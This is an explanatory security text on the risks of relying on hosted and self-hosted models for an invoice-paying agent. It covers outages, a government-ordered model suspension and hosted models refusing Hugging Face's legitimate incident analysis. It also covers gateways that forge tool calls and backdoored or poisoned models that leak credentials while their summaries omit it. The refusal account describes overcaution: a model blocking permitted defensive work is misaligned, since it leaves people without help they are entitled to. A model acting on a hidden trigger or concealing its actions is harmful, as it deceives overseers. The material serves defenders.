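An operator that calls a hosted model needs more from the provider than a stable version. The provider has to respond to requests, have enough computing power to respond promptly, keep the operator as a customer, keep its rules roughly the same, protect the text it receives and return the model's reply unaltered. Each of these can fail because of an attack, an accident or somebody's decision. The table gives examples for the invoice agent.

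| What the operator relies on | Attack | Accident | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Somebody floods the provider with traffic | A faulty update takes servers offline | The provider switches a service off during an incident |
| Capacity | A thief uses up the operator's quota with a stolen key | Demand surges when a rival provider fails | The provider lowers the operator's limit |
| Continued access | A thief uses the stolen key for banned work and gets the account closed | An automatic abuse check closes the wrong account | The provider, the gateway or a government ends access |
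| Stable terms and safeguards | A fraudster words an invoice so that the model refuses to process it | A new filter blocks ordinary invoices | The provider changes its prices, terms or filters |
| Confidentiality | An intruder copies the provider's logs | A misconfigured database exposes them | A court orders the provider to keep them |
| Integrity of the reply | A malicious gateway edits a payment call | A serving fault garbles it | A gateway reroutes the request to save money |

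Decisions caused all three of the 2026 disruptions described below. They tend to get less attention than attacks, which security teams are used to, or accidents, which IT departments are used to.

### Outages and withdrawn access

OpenAI traced its outage of 10 June 2025 to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. ChatGPT and the API returned errors for much of the day. Two days later, a blank field in a policy update crashed the system that authorises Google Cloud API requests, and services failed in regions around the world. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file brought down much of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Many users lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, although neither model had a fault.

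Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a US government order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the export-control order on 12 June, the same month it launched the model. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, and left its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies and their customers now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

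Anthropic usually gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but that did not help a customer whose agent ran on Fable 5 that evening. The model was evidently available again to at least some customers by mid-July, when Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, tried to use a Fable model.

OpenAI gave much more warning when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, proposed a shutoff on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said it would supply no new models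 in the meantime.

OpenAI did not go through with the shutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a report by the French technology site Clubic. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, but neither company has explained them.

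A team that had moved its agents off OpenAI's models by 12 November therefore did work that turned out to be unnecessary. Preparing was probably still right, because nobody outside the two companies could have known the outcome. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, at standard prices, which would have been easier than moving. Only Cursor's contract was ending. An operator that reaches its model through a gateway faces much the same risk, since the gateway's contract with the provider can end for reasons unrelated to the operator.

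### Refusals in the middle of an incident

A provider can refuse a request even when its service is running and the customer's account is in good standing. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the defenders first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work.

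Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours, when it would normally take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable self-hosted model before they need it. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

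Refusals are hard to plan for because they depend on the content of the request. Hugging Face could have sent the commercial models a hundred ordinary test requests without seeing a refusal. An operator can learn more by testing with the material it would need to analyse in an emergency. For the invoice agent, that might be a batch of fraudulent invoices.

The right fallback also differs from case to case.

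| Event | Fallback that would probably have worked | Fallback that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outage, June 2025 | Another provider | Another OpenAI model |
| Cloudflare's outage, November 2025 | A model on the operator's own servers | A second provider that also relied on Cloudflare |
| Fable 5 suspension | Another Anthropic model | A second account for Fable 5 |
| Planned Cursor cutoff | The operator's own OpenAI key | Another OpenAI model under Cursor's contract |
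| Hugging Face's refusals | An open-weight model on its own servers | A hosted model with similar safeguards |

### What the provider sees

The provider receives everything the harness sends the model, which for the invoice agent includes suppliers' bank details. Each call repeats the conversation so far, so the harness can send those details three times for an invoice that takes four calls.

A court can override a provider's promise to delete the text. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers who had no zero-retention agreement, even though they were not parties to the case. The obligation lasted until September.

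Not sending a secret at all is therefore safer. The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for people who maintain open-source software, describes two such controls. Private mailing-list content may go only to approved models, and the skill stops if the model is not approved. A redactor also replaces third parties' personal details with identifiers before the text reaches any model, and the table linking identifiers to people stays with the operator.

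The invoice agent could do the same with bank details. The harness would show the model "account A" and fill in the real number just before it instructs the bank. This also protects the payment, because nobody between the harness and the model can swap an account number that isn't in the message. Random labels are better here than Magpie's identifiers, which are hashes, because a fraudster with a list of suppliers' account numbers could check which ones match the hashes. The method doesn't work for a new supplier, because the model has to read the account number from the invoice.

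### The gateway can read and change everything

Many operators use a gateway, also called a router or relay. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons, including managing keys in one place, cutting costs and switching to another model when one fails.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how a gateway can read and alter the traffic between an agent and its model provider. The agent signs in with a credential the gateway issued. The gateway then picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and returns the reply. Both connections are encrypted, but the first ends at the gateway and the second begins there, so the gateway holds the prompt, the reply and every tool call in readable form. If it alters a tool call, the agent runs the altered version with the agent's own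 permissions. For a coding agent, this can mean running shell commands with the developer's full authority.

The model's caution doesn't protect against this. Even if a model correctly refuses to pay a suspicious invoice, the gateway could replace the refusal with a payment call. The bank would see a valid credential, and the operator's log would show a reply that appeared to come from the model.

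Researchers have found such gateways in use. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) set out to measure attacks by intermediaries. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, they found malicious routers in the wild that can manipulate tool calls or steal secrets. An OECD incident entry, *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), reports that the attacks led to thefts of cryptocurrency and credentials, but its summary is AI-generated, so it adds little to the research.

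In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened for harmful packages, commands and web addresses in 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and set-up requests, and found no confirmed cases of injected content.

This is less reassuring than it may seem from the number of replies, because they came from only 20 relays. Even in a random sample, finding no bad relay among 20 is compatible with up to 14% of all relays being bad. This sample was not random, because Wu and colleagues mostly chose services that took cards or PayPal and had English websites. They also sent all requests from the United States. The requests contained no credentials and ran no tools, so a relay that waits for something worth stealing would have had no reason to act. Wu and colleagues note that their result is compatible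 with the attacks found in other settings.

They did find two problems besides the differences in answers that can indicate a misstated model. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Suppose the invoice agent's harness disables tools and asks for a summary of the day's work, but gets back a payment call. If the harness runs every call it receives, it will make the payment. It should therefore keep its own record of which tools each request allowed and reject calls to any others.

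The other problem was billing. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported, including unexplained extra tokens at one of them. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens add 30 cents to a request, or $1.20 to an invoice that takes four requests to process. The study doesn't establish whether the relays added hidden text to the request or counted tokens differently. Hidden text would be more serious because it could also change what the agent does.

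An operator can run its own gateway, which removes the outside company from the route. The gateway is still an attractive target because it holds the keys to accounts with several providers. Wu and colleagues cite a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, that could expose the credentials it manages even when its operator is honest. The defences they list include signed replies and a gateway whose forwarding code runs in protected hardware that the client checks before sending anything. Both need support from the gateway or the provider.

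Without such support, a direct connection to the provider is the simplest protection for an agent that moves money. If the operator needs a gateway, the harness should treat every reply as possibly forged. The account-number check still works, because the gateway can't edit the operator's own supplier record. But it won't catch an inflated payment to a genuine supplier if the amount is below the limit, so the harness also has to compare the amount with the purchase order.

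### Two providers and one shared cause

The obvious answer to an outage is a second provider. Suppose each of two providers is up 99.5% of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the probability that both are down at a given moment is

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025,$$

which comes to about 13 minutes a year.

Independence is a strong assumption. Both providers may rent servers from the same cloud company or use the same network service, as the Cloudflare outage showed. Let $u$ be the fraction of time each provider is down, and $c$ the part of it that comes from a cause that takes down both. Then the fraction of time both are down is roughly

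$$P(\text{both down}) \approx c + (u-c)^2.$$

| Time that a shared cause takes both down | Both down, per year |
|---|---|
| Never | 13 minutes |
| 0.01% | 65 minutes |
| 0.1% | 8.9 hours |

If a shared cause takes both providers down just 0.1% of the time, they are down together for about 40 times as long as in the simple calculation. The second provider still helps, cutting downtime from 44 hours to 9, but making either provider more reliable on its own hardly reduces it further. The operator gains more by choosing a backup that uses a different cloud and network service, and by not putting both providers behind a single gateway, which would be another shared cause.

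The switch to the backup can also fail. If it fails one time in twenty, the agent loses about another 2.2 hours a year, ten times the 13 minutes. An untested switch could easily fail more often, because keys expire and unused accounts often have low spending limits. The backup may also be slow during an outage, because the first provider's other customers will be switching too.

An outage can also interrupt the agent partway through processing an invoice. Suppose the first provider fails just after the harness has instructed the bank to pay. If the backup restarts the invoice, it may pay twice. The harness can prevent this by giving each invoice one payment reference and refusing to use it a second time.

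The backup is also a different model, so it needs the same tests as an upgrade. At the sample sizes in the previous section, this could mean several hundred test runs for a model that handles about 0.5% of invoices. The operator has to repeat the tests when either model changes. For a small company it may well be cheaper to let invoices wait a day.

Automatic switching also gives attackers an opening. If the harness switches to the backup whenever the main model refuses, a fraudster can write an invoice that provokes a refusal and so send it to the backup, which may be the weaker model. A timeout or server error is a good reason to switch automatically, but if the model refuses a stranger's document, a person should review it. Hugging Face's team also switched models after refusals, but the decision was made by people who knew what the material was.

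### Many agents that fail alike

Agents that run on the same model share its faults. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and each model has a 1% chance of malfunctioning on a given day. If every agent ran on a different model and the models malfunctioned independently, an average of 0.4 agents would fail each day, and more than three would almost never fail on the same day. If all 40 ran on one model, the average would still be 0.4, but on about one day in a hundred all 40 would fail together, which is too many for staff who can cover for only two.

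Concentration also makes attacks easier to repeat. Hidden text that fools one invoice agent is likely to fool others on the same model, so a fraudster can test it once and send it to a thousand companies. An outage could also affect suppliers, if many of their customers stopped paying on the same morning.

Using several models only partly reduces this risk, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among three wrong options. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models, which operators are most likely to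 choose, also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

This matters for an operator that uses a second model to check the first. Suppose each model misreads 200 invoices out of 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would misread only about 4 of the same invoices. Suppose instead that the second model misreads 30% of the invoices that the first one misreads (a figure assumed for this example), and that 60% of those shared errors match, as in the benchmark.

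| Result per 10,000 invoices | Number |
|---|---|
| First model wrong | 200 |
| Both wrong | 60 |
| Both wrong in the same way, so the check passes | 36 |
| First model wrong and the check catches it | 164 |
| First model right, but the check raises an alarm | 140 |

The check is well worth having because it catches 82% of the errors, and it sends about 300 invoices to a person. But it lets through 36 wrong payments, when we would expect at most 4 if errors were independent. The missed cases are also likely to be the hard ones, such as ambiguous dates and poor scans.

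The checker may also be biased. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more similar as capabilities improved. If that trend has continued, using one model to check another is less useful now than it was in 2025.

An operator can run both models on the same test invoices and count the errors they share. A slightly less accurate checker may be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Ordinary code has an even greater advantage, because a comparison with the purchase order can fail but won't misread a date just because the model did.

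### Leaving the provider out of the threat model

Some threat models exclude the provider. A careful example is Apache Magpie's, which its maintainers reviewed in November 2026. In it, the provider's infrastructure is "treated as a trusted component" that needs its own threat model. It also excludes malicious providers from its list of attackers and puts denial of service against model APIs out of scope. When a user reported that models were refusing security analysis, the maintainers classed this as a dependency's problem and kept it as a feature request.

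The exclusion makes sense because the project's volunteers use the document to decide which reports describe a flaw that they should fix, and they can't fix OpenAI's servers. Magpie also trusts the provider less than the exclusion suggests. It regards the model as a "semi-trusted executor" that outside text can steer. A person must approve changes such as opening a pull request, and separate software inspects commands before they run. These controls apply equally to injected instructions and honest mistakes, and they would also apply to many bad commands from a dishonest provider. The exclusion therefore weakens Magpie's integrity relatively little.

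Guards on commands cannot restore a provider that has gone offline, or stop one from keeping text that it promised to delete. Refusals are also a problem for Magpie, because it helps maintainers handle vulnerability reports, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that models may refuse such work just when it is urgent. Magpie also relies on an encrypted connection to establish who sent a reply, but when a maintainer connects through a gateway, the connection identifies only the gateway.

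Unlike a software project, an operator answers for late payments and leaked bank details no matter who caused them, so it should treat the provider as a dependency that can fail, even if it doesn't suspect malice. For each row of the first table in this section, the operator can write down what it assumes, what evidence it has and what happens if the assumption is wrong. For availability, the invoice agent's entry might read: "We assume 99.5%. We measured 99.3% from our own logs over the past year. If the service is down for more than a day, staff pay anything due that week by hand."

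### What contracts and financial rules add

A contract can turn some of these assumptions into obligations. The Cursor case shows that notice and cancellation clauses matter, since the agreement set a maximum notice period and let OpenAI cancel after a change of control. An operator should also look for limits on how long the provider keeps data, a list of subcontractors, and a duty to report incidents. Uptime promises often give less protection than they appear to, because the usual remedy is a credit against the next bill. The credit for a day's outage may be a few dollars, no matter how many suppliers charge the operator late fees as a result.

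Financial regulators have gone further because they worry about many firms depending on the same supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers outside suppliers of digital services, which would normally include a hosted model. An ordinary company that pays its own suppliers is outside the law, but the requirements make a good checklist for it too:

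- Keep a register of all contracts for digital services.
- Before signing for an important function, assess how hard the supplier would be to replace and how much the firm already relies on it.
- State in the contract where the supplier processes data, whether it may use subcontractors, what service levels apply and how much notice each side must give.
- For important functions, secure rights to inspect and audit the supplier.
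- Keep a tested exit plan for those functions, with a transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

A small firm may find it difficult to get audit rights from a large model provider, which has little reason to negotiate them with a small customer. A gateway adds another company to the supply chain, and the firm has to know who the gateway's suppliers are. European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, included large cloud companies that also host models. In the United States, the banking agencies' joint 2023 guidance covers similar topics, from choosing a supplier to ending the contract, but it is not binding.

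A transition period would have helped an operator facing a cutoff like Cursor's, but not on the evening Anthropic disabled Fable 5, because a contract can't override a government order. So the operator's exit plan has to work without the provider's cooperation. For the invoice agent, the simplest plan is to have people pay the most urgent invoices by hand, which requires at least two employees who still know how to do it and have access to the bank.

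## What if the model was tampered with before the agent used it?

An agent can be compromised even if the operator has confirmed that it is running exactly the model requested, because someone may have altered that model earlier. This matters most for a self-hosted fallback like the one Hugging Face recommends, since several people unknown to the operator may handle the model's files before the operator receives them.

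### From training data to a running model

Suppose the invoice agent's operator wants to run an open-weight model on its own servers when the provider is down. The table covers that model's path from its training data to the moment the server loads it.

| Stage | Who could alter the model | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anybody whose web pages the developer collects | Usually a general description |
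| Pretraining, the first and longest training run | The developer's staff, or an intruder | Whatever the developer reports |
| Fine-tuning and adapters | The developer, its data suppliers, or anyone who trains the model further and republishes it | The weights, and perhaps a description of the training |
| Packaging | Whoever converts the weights into a convenient file | The whole file |
| Repository | Whoever controls the account | Account name, hashes, scan results, number of downloads |
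| Loading | Authors of the loading software, the operator's own staff | Everything, if somebody looks |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and people often publish adapters separately from the model. The most common kind is LoRA.

Packaging is easy to overlook. Developers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantise them and bundle them into a single file, often in GGUF format. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Many people take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

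With a hosted model, the provider handles the last three stages itself, so outsiders have much less opportunity to interfere. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that alters a file that comes with the model. For closed models, the researchers could only imitate the effect by adding text to the system prompt. But the customer can't inspect anything. An operator that downloads weights has more people to worry about, but also has more ways to check their work. Poisoned training data is a risk in both cases.

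### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Somebody who poisons training data may want to make the model worse in general, but a backdoor is more useful because it stays hidden. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the behaviour of a backdoored agent as

$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

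where $o$ is what the agent observes, $t$ is the trigger, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious behaviour and $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal one. A test without the trigger measures only $\pi^{\star}$, which may be excellent. If the trigger appears in one invoice out of 10,000, the 430 runs of a typical upgrade test have about a 4% chance of including it even once. If the trigger is a date next year, they have no chance at all.

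Guessing triggers is a poor way to find a backdoor, because a trigger isn't always an odd word or code. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model.

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers trained models to behave well until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then to write code with security flaws or insult the user. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial training taught the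 model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model appeared safer while the backdoor remained. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment shows how persistent backdoors can be but not how common they are.

Detection has been easier than removal, at least for these models. In a follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations. The training required no knowledge of the trigger, only generic pairs of answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Running such a probe requires access to the weights, which customers of a hosted model don't have. It is also unclear how well probes would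 work on backdoors designed to evade them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activations, improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then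 a trigger, then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Reaching 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

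In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. An operator that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices therefore can't count on a large number of clean invoices to dilute a few hundred poisoned ones.

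The study makes poisoning look easier than people had thought, but it does not include a complete attack on a finished product, such as one that steals a payment. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce, and in an invoice agent it would mostly delay payments. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

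### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not reveal a problem. Developers often train a new model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of the results, and ask the student 50 questions about its preferences. In a version with owls, the student named the teacher's favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% otherwise,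 according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The peer-reviewed paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can pass to a student in the same way.

Subliminal learning occurs only under narrow conditions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why the teacher and student models must start from the same weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two Llama 3 student models.

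Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the LoRA adapters that most of these experiments use for training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* suggests instead that the usual adapters may make it harder for the student to learn the trait. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't settle the question for the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

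For an operator, subliminal learning is mainly a reason to find out which teacher produced the training data. The traits in published experiments are mostly simple, such as a preference for owls, which is much simpler than a rule about which account to pay. The training data also gives defenders some help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* could approximately reconstruct the teacher's hidden instruction from the data, even when the student had learned nothing from it.

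### Backdoors that make agents misuse their tools

In an agent, a backdoor can produce a tool call, which the harness then runs, rather than just bad text as in a chatbot. Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways of planting a backdoor that makes an agent send private information to an outside server. They used two benchmarks, one where the agent serves customers through tools and one where it browses simulated websites. The table shows how often the agent sent the information when the trigger was present.

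| How the backdoor got in | Customer-service tools | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | 97% with 100 examples | 99% with 454 examples |
| A backdoored base model, which the victim then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| A poisoned environment | 100% | 92% |

In the third case, the attacker hides instructions in a web page and never touches the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent browse or use tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. If the teacher reads the page and obeys the hidden instructions, the cheaper agent is trained to obey them too. Before this training, the same hidden text had fooled the cheaper agents only 17% and 41% of the time. An operator that trains its invoice agent on recordings from suppliers' websites would face the same risk.

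The backdoored agents also did their normal work better than the untrained models, so a company comparing the two would have preferred the backdoored ones. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised one agent's success rate from 35% to about 45%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

The defences performed poorly. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web examples from the third route. That left more than 370 in the data, and about 225 had been enough for the backdoor to start working in the earlier tests. A detector that examines changes in the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of legitimate customer-service tasks and every legitimate web task.

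Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues had more success with detection in *SilentCall* (2026). They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to work normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agent added a second command that uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. In the standard test its replies never mentioned the upload, so a person who read the agent's summaries instead of its tool calls would have missed every one. The replies omitted the upload because the training examples contained the extra command but no mention of it. The original models, before fine-tuning, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result.

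None of the 18 benchmarks revealed the backdoor. As in pretraining, the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Across 161 training runs, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually also activated without its trigger, which makes it much easier to detect.

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to catch the backdoor as the agent acted. A small classifier checks each tool call, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in context. Together they caught practically every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about 69 false alarms a month for an agent that makes 4,000 legitimate calls. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) had excluded backdoors in the weights on the grounds that detecting them requires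 inspecting the model rather than monitoring its behaviour. The *SilentCall* result suggests that this was too pessimistic.

The result has a serious limit, though, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload to the same address, and almost any filter would flag a command that sends credentials to an unknown server. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) disguised its leaks as ordinary information lookups, and Pallakonda and colleagues report that common guardrail products failed to stop them. A backdoored invoice agent would be even harder to catch, since it could do its damage through the payment tool it uses all day, and a general-purpose filter has no way to detect a wrong account number.

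### Malicious code, altered templates and reused names

The attacks above change what the model outputs. Malicious code in a model file instead runs on the operator's server when somebody loads the file, before the model has answered anything. Some older formats, notably Python's pickle, allow a file to contain executable code as well as data. An attacker can use this code to steal keys or take over the server, and the harness's limits on tools don't stop it because it never goes through the harness.

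In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. Some of the uploads may have been researchers' experiments. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this kind of attack by storing only numbers and descriptive text, but they don't prevent backdoors in the model itself, which are stored in those numbers.

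A chat template is a short program, bundled with the model, that arranges the conversation into the format the model requires. Fogel and colleagues altered only this program and left the developer's weights unchanged. When a request contained an ordinary phrase they had chosen, the template added hidden instructions above everything the operator had written.

Across 18 models, the altered template cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and had almost no effect when it was absent. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Two real agent programs were also tested with altered models. A shopping agent leaked the user's card details in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent building a web application added a script that stole users' login details, and didn't mention the script in its explanation. On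 a benchmark with a wider range of tasks, success ranged from 19% to 69% depending on the model.

Defences against prompt injection hardly helped, because they filter what arrives from outside and these instructions came from the model's own packaging. One defence cut the attack rate on a model from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any of its normal tasks. Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners for malware and unsafe files raised no warnings. They removed the uploads afterwards. They also reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

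In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running models, also let a template run arbitrary commands on the computer (CVE-2024-34359). An update fixed the flaw, but a fully updated program will still apply a template that only adds instructions for the model.

The third problem is that someone else may gain control of the address from which the operator downloads the model. The address usually combines an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Software that still requests that address then downloads the replacement. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 against model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. An operator can avoid the problem by requesting an exact revision, identified by its hash, and keeping its own copy.

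### What a signature proves

A hash shows whether the operator's copy of a file matches the published one. It helps little if it comes from the same page as the file, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both. For a stronger check, the publisher can sign a list of all the files' hashes with a private key. The operator can then verify that the holder of that key signed exactly these files.

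A valid signature proves where the weights came from, but not that they are harmless. The publisher of a model like *SilentCall* could sign it properly, and every check would pass. A reputable developer could also sign a poisoned model without knowing what was in its training data.

| What somebody altered | Evidence so far | Does a valid signature help? | Other useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file | Found in the wild | Only if the signer is honest | Data-only format, isolated server |
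| The model at a reused address | Demonstrated on live services | Yes, the new owner lacks the key | Exact revision, own copy |
| The chat template | Researchers' own uploads and tests | Yes, if the original developer signed the template | Comparison with the developer's template |
| The weights, by the publisher | Laboratory experiments | No | Backdoor scan, checks on tool calls |
| The training data | Laboratory experiments | No | Backdoor scan, checks on tool calls |

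The original developer's signature also doesn't cover a quantised copy, because quantising a model produces a different file. Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of who built them. The simplest solution is for the operator to download the developer's signed weights and quantise them itself, which usually takes far less computation than training.

Comparing templates also takes little effort, because a template is readable text. But companies often have good reasons to change their templates, so a comparison flags harmless edits too. Somebody can read every difference for one invoice agent, but a repository with thousands of templates needs an automatic scanner, and an attacker can disguise the added lines to get past it.

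A bill of materials for an AI system lists what went into it, such as the base model, adapters, datasets and software, with versions and sources. Two common standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If somebody discovers a backdoor in a popular adapter, a company with 40 agents can use these lists to look up which agents use the adapter and which other models the company trained on those agents' outputs. A bill of materials doesn't detect tampering by itself, and a dishonest publisher can leave out a poisoned dataset.

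Scanners look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft described one in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner did less well on backdoors with variable output, reconstructing a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. A backdoor in the invoice model would probably be of this harder kind, because a wrong payment varies with the invoice.

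Other methods look for weaker signs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger of a known sleeper agent, although none of them activated it. Such phrases could still make an analyst suspicious. Pallakonda and colleagues sampled their models at very high temperature, and the hidden upload appeared in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. It never appeared in 12,000 trials of a clean model. However, they recognised the upload because they already knew what it looked like. A clean scan is therefore mild reassurance, and it seems unwise to widen an agent's permissions because of one.

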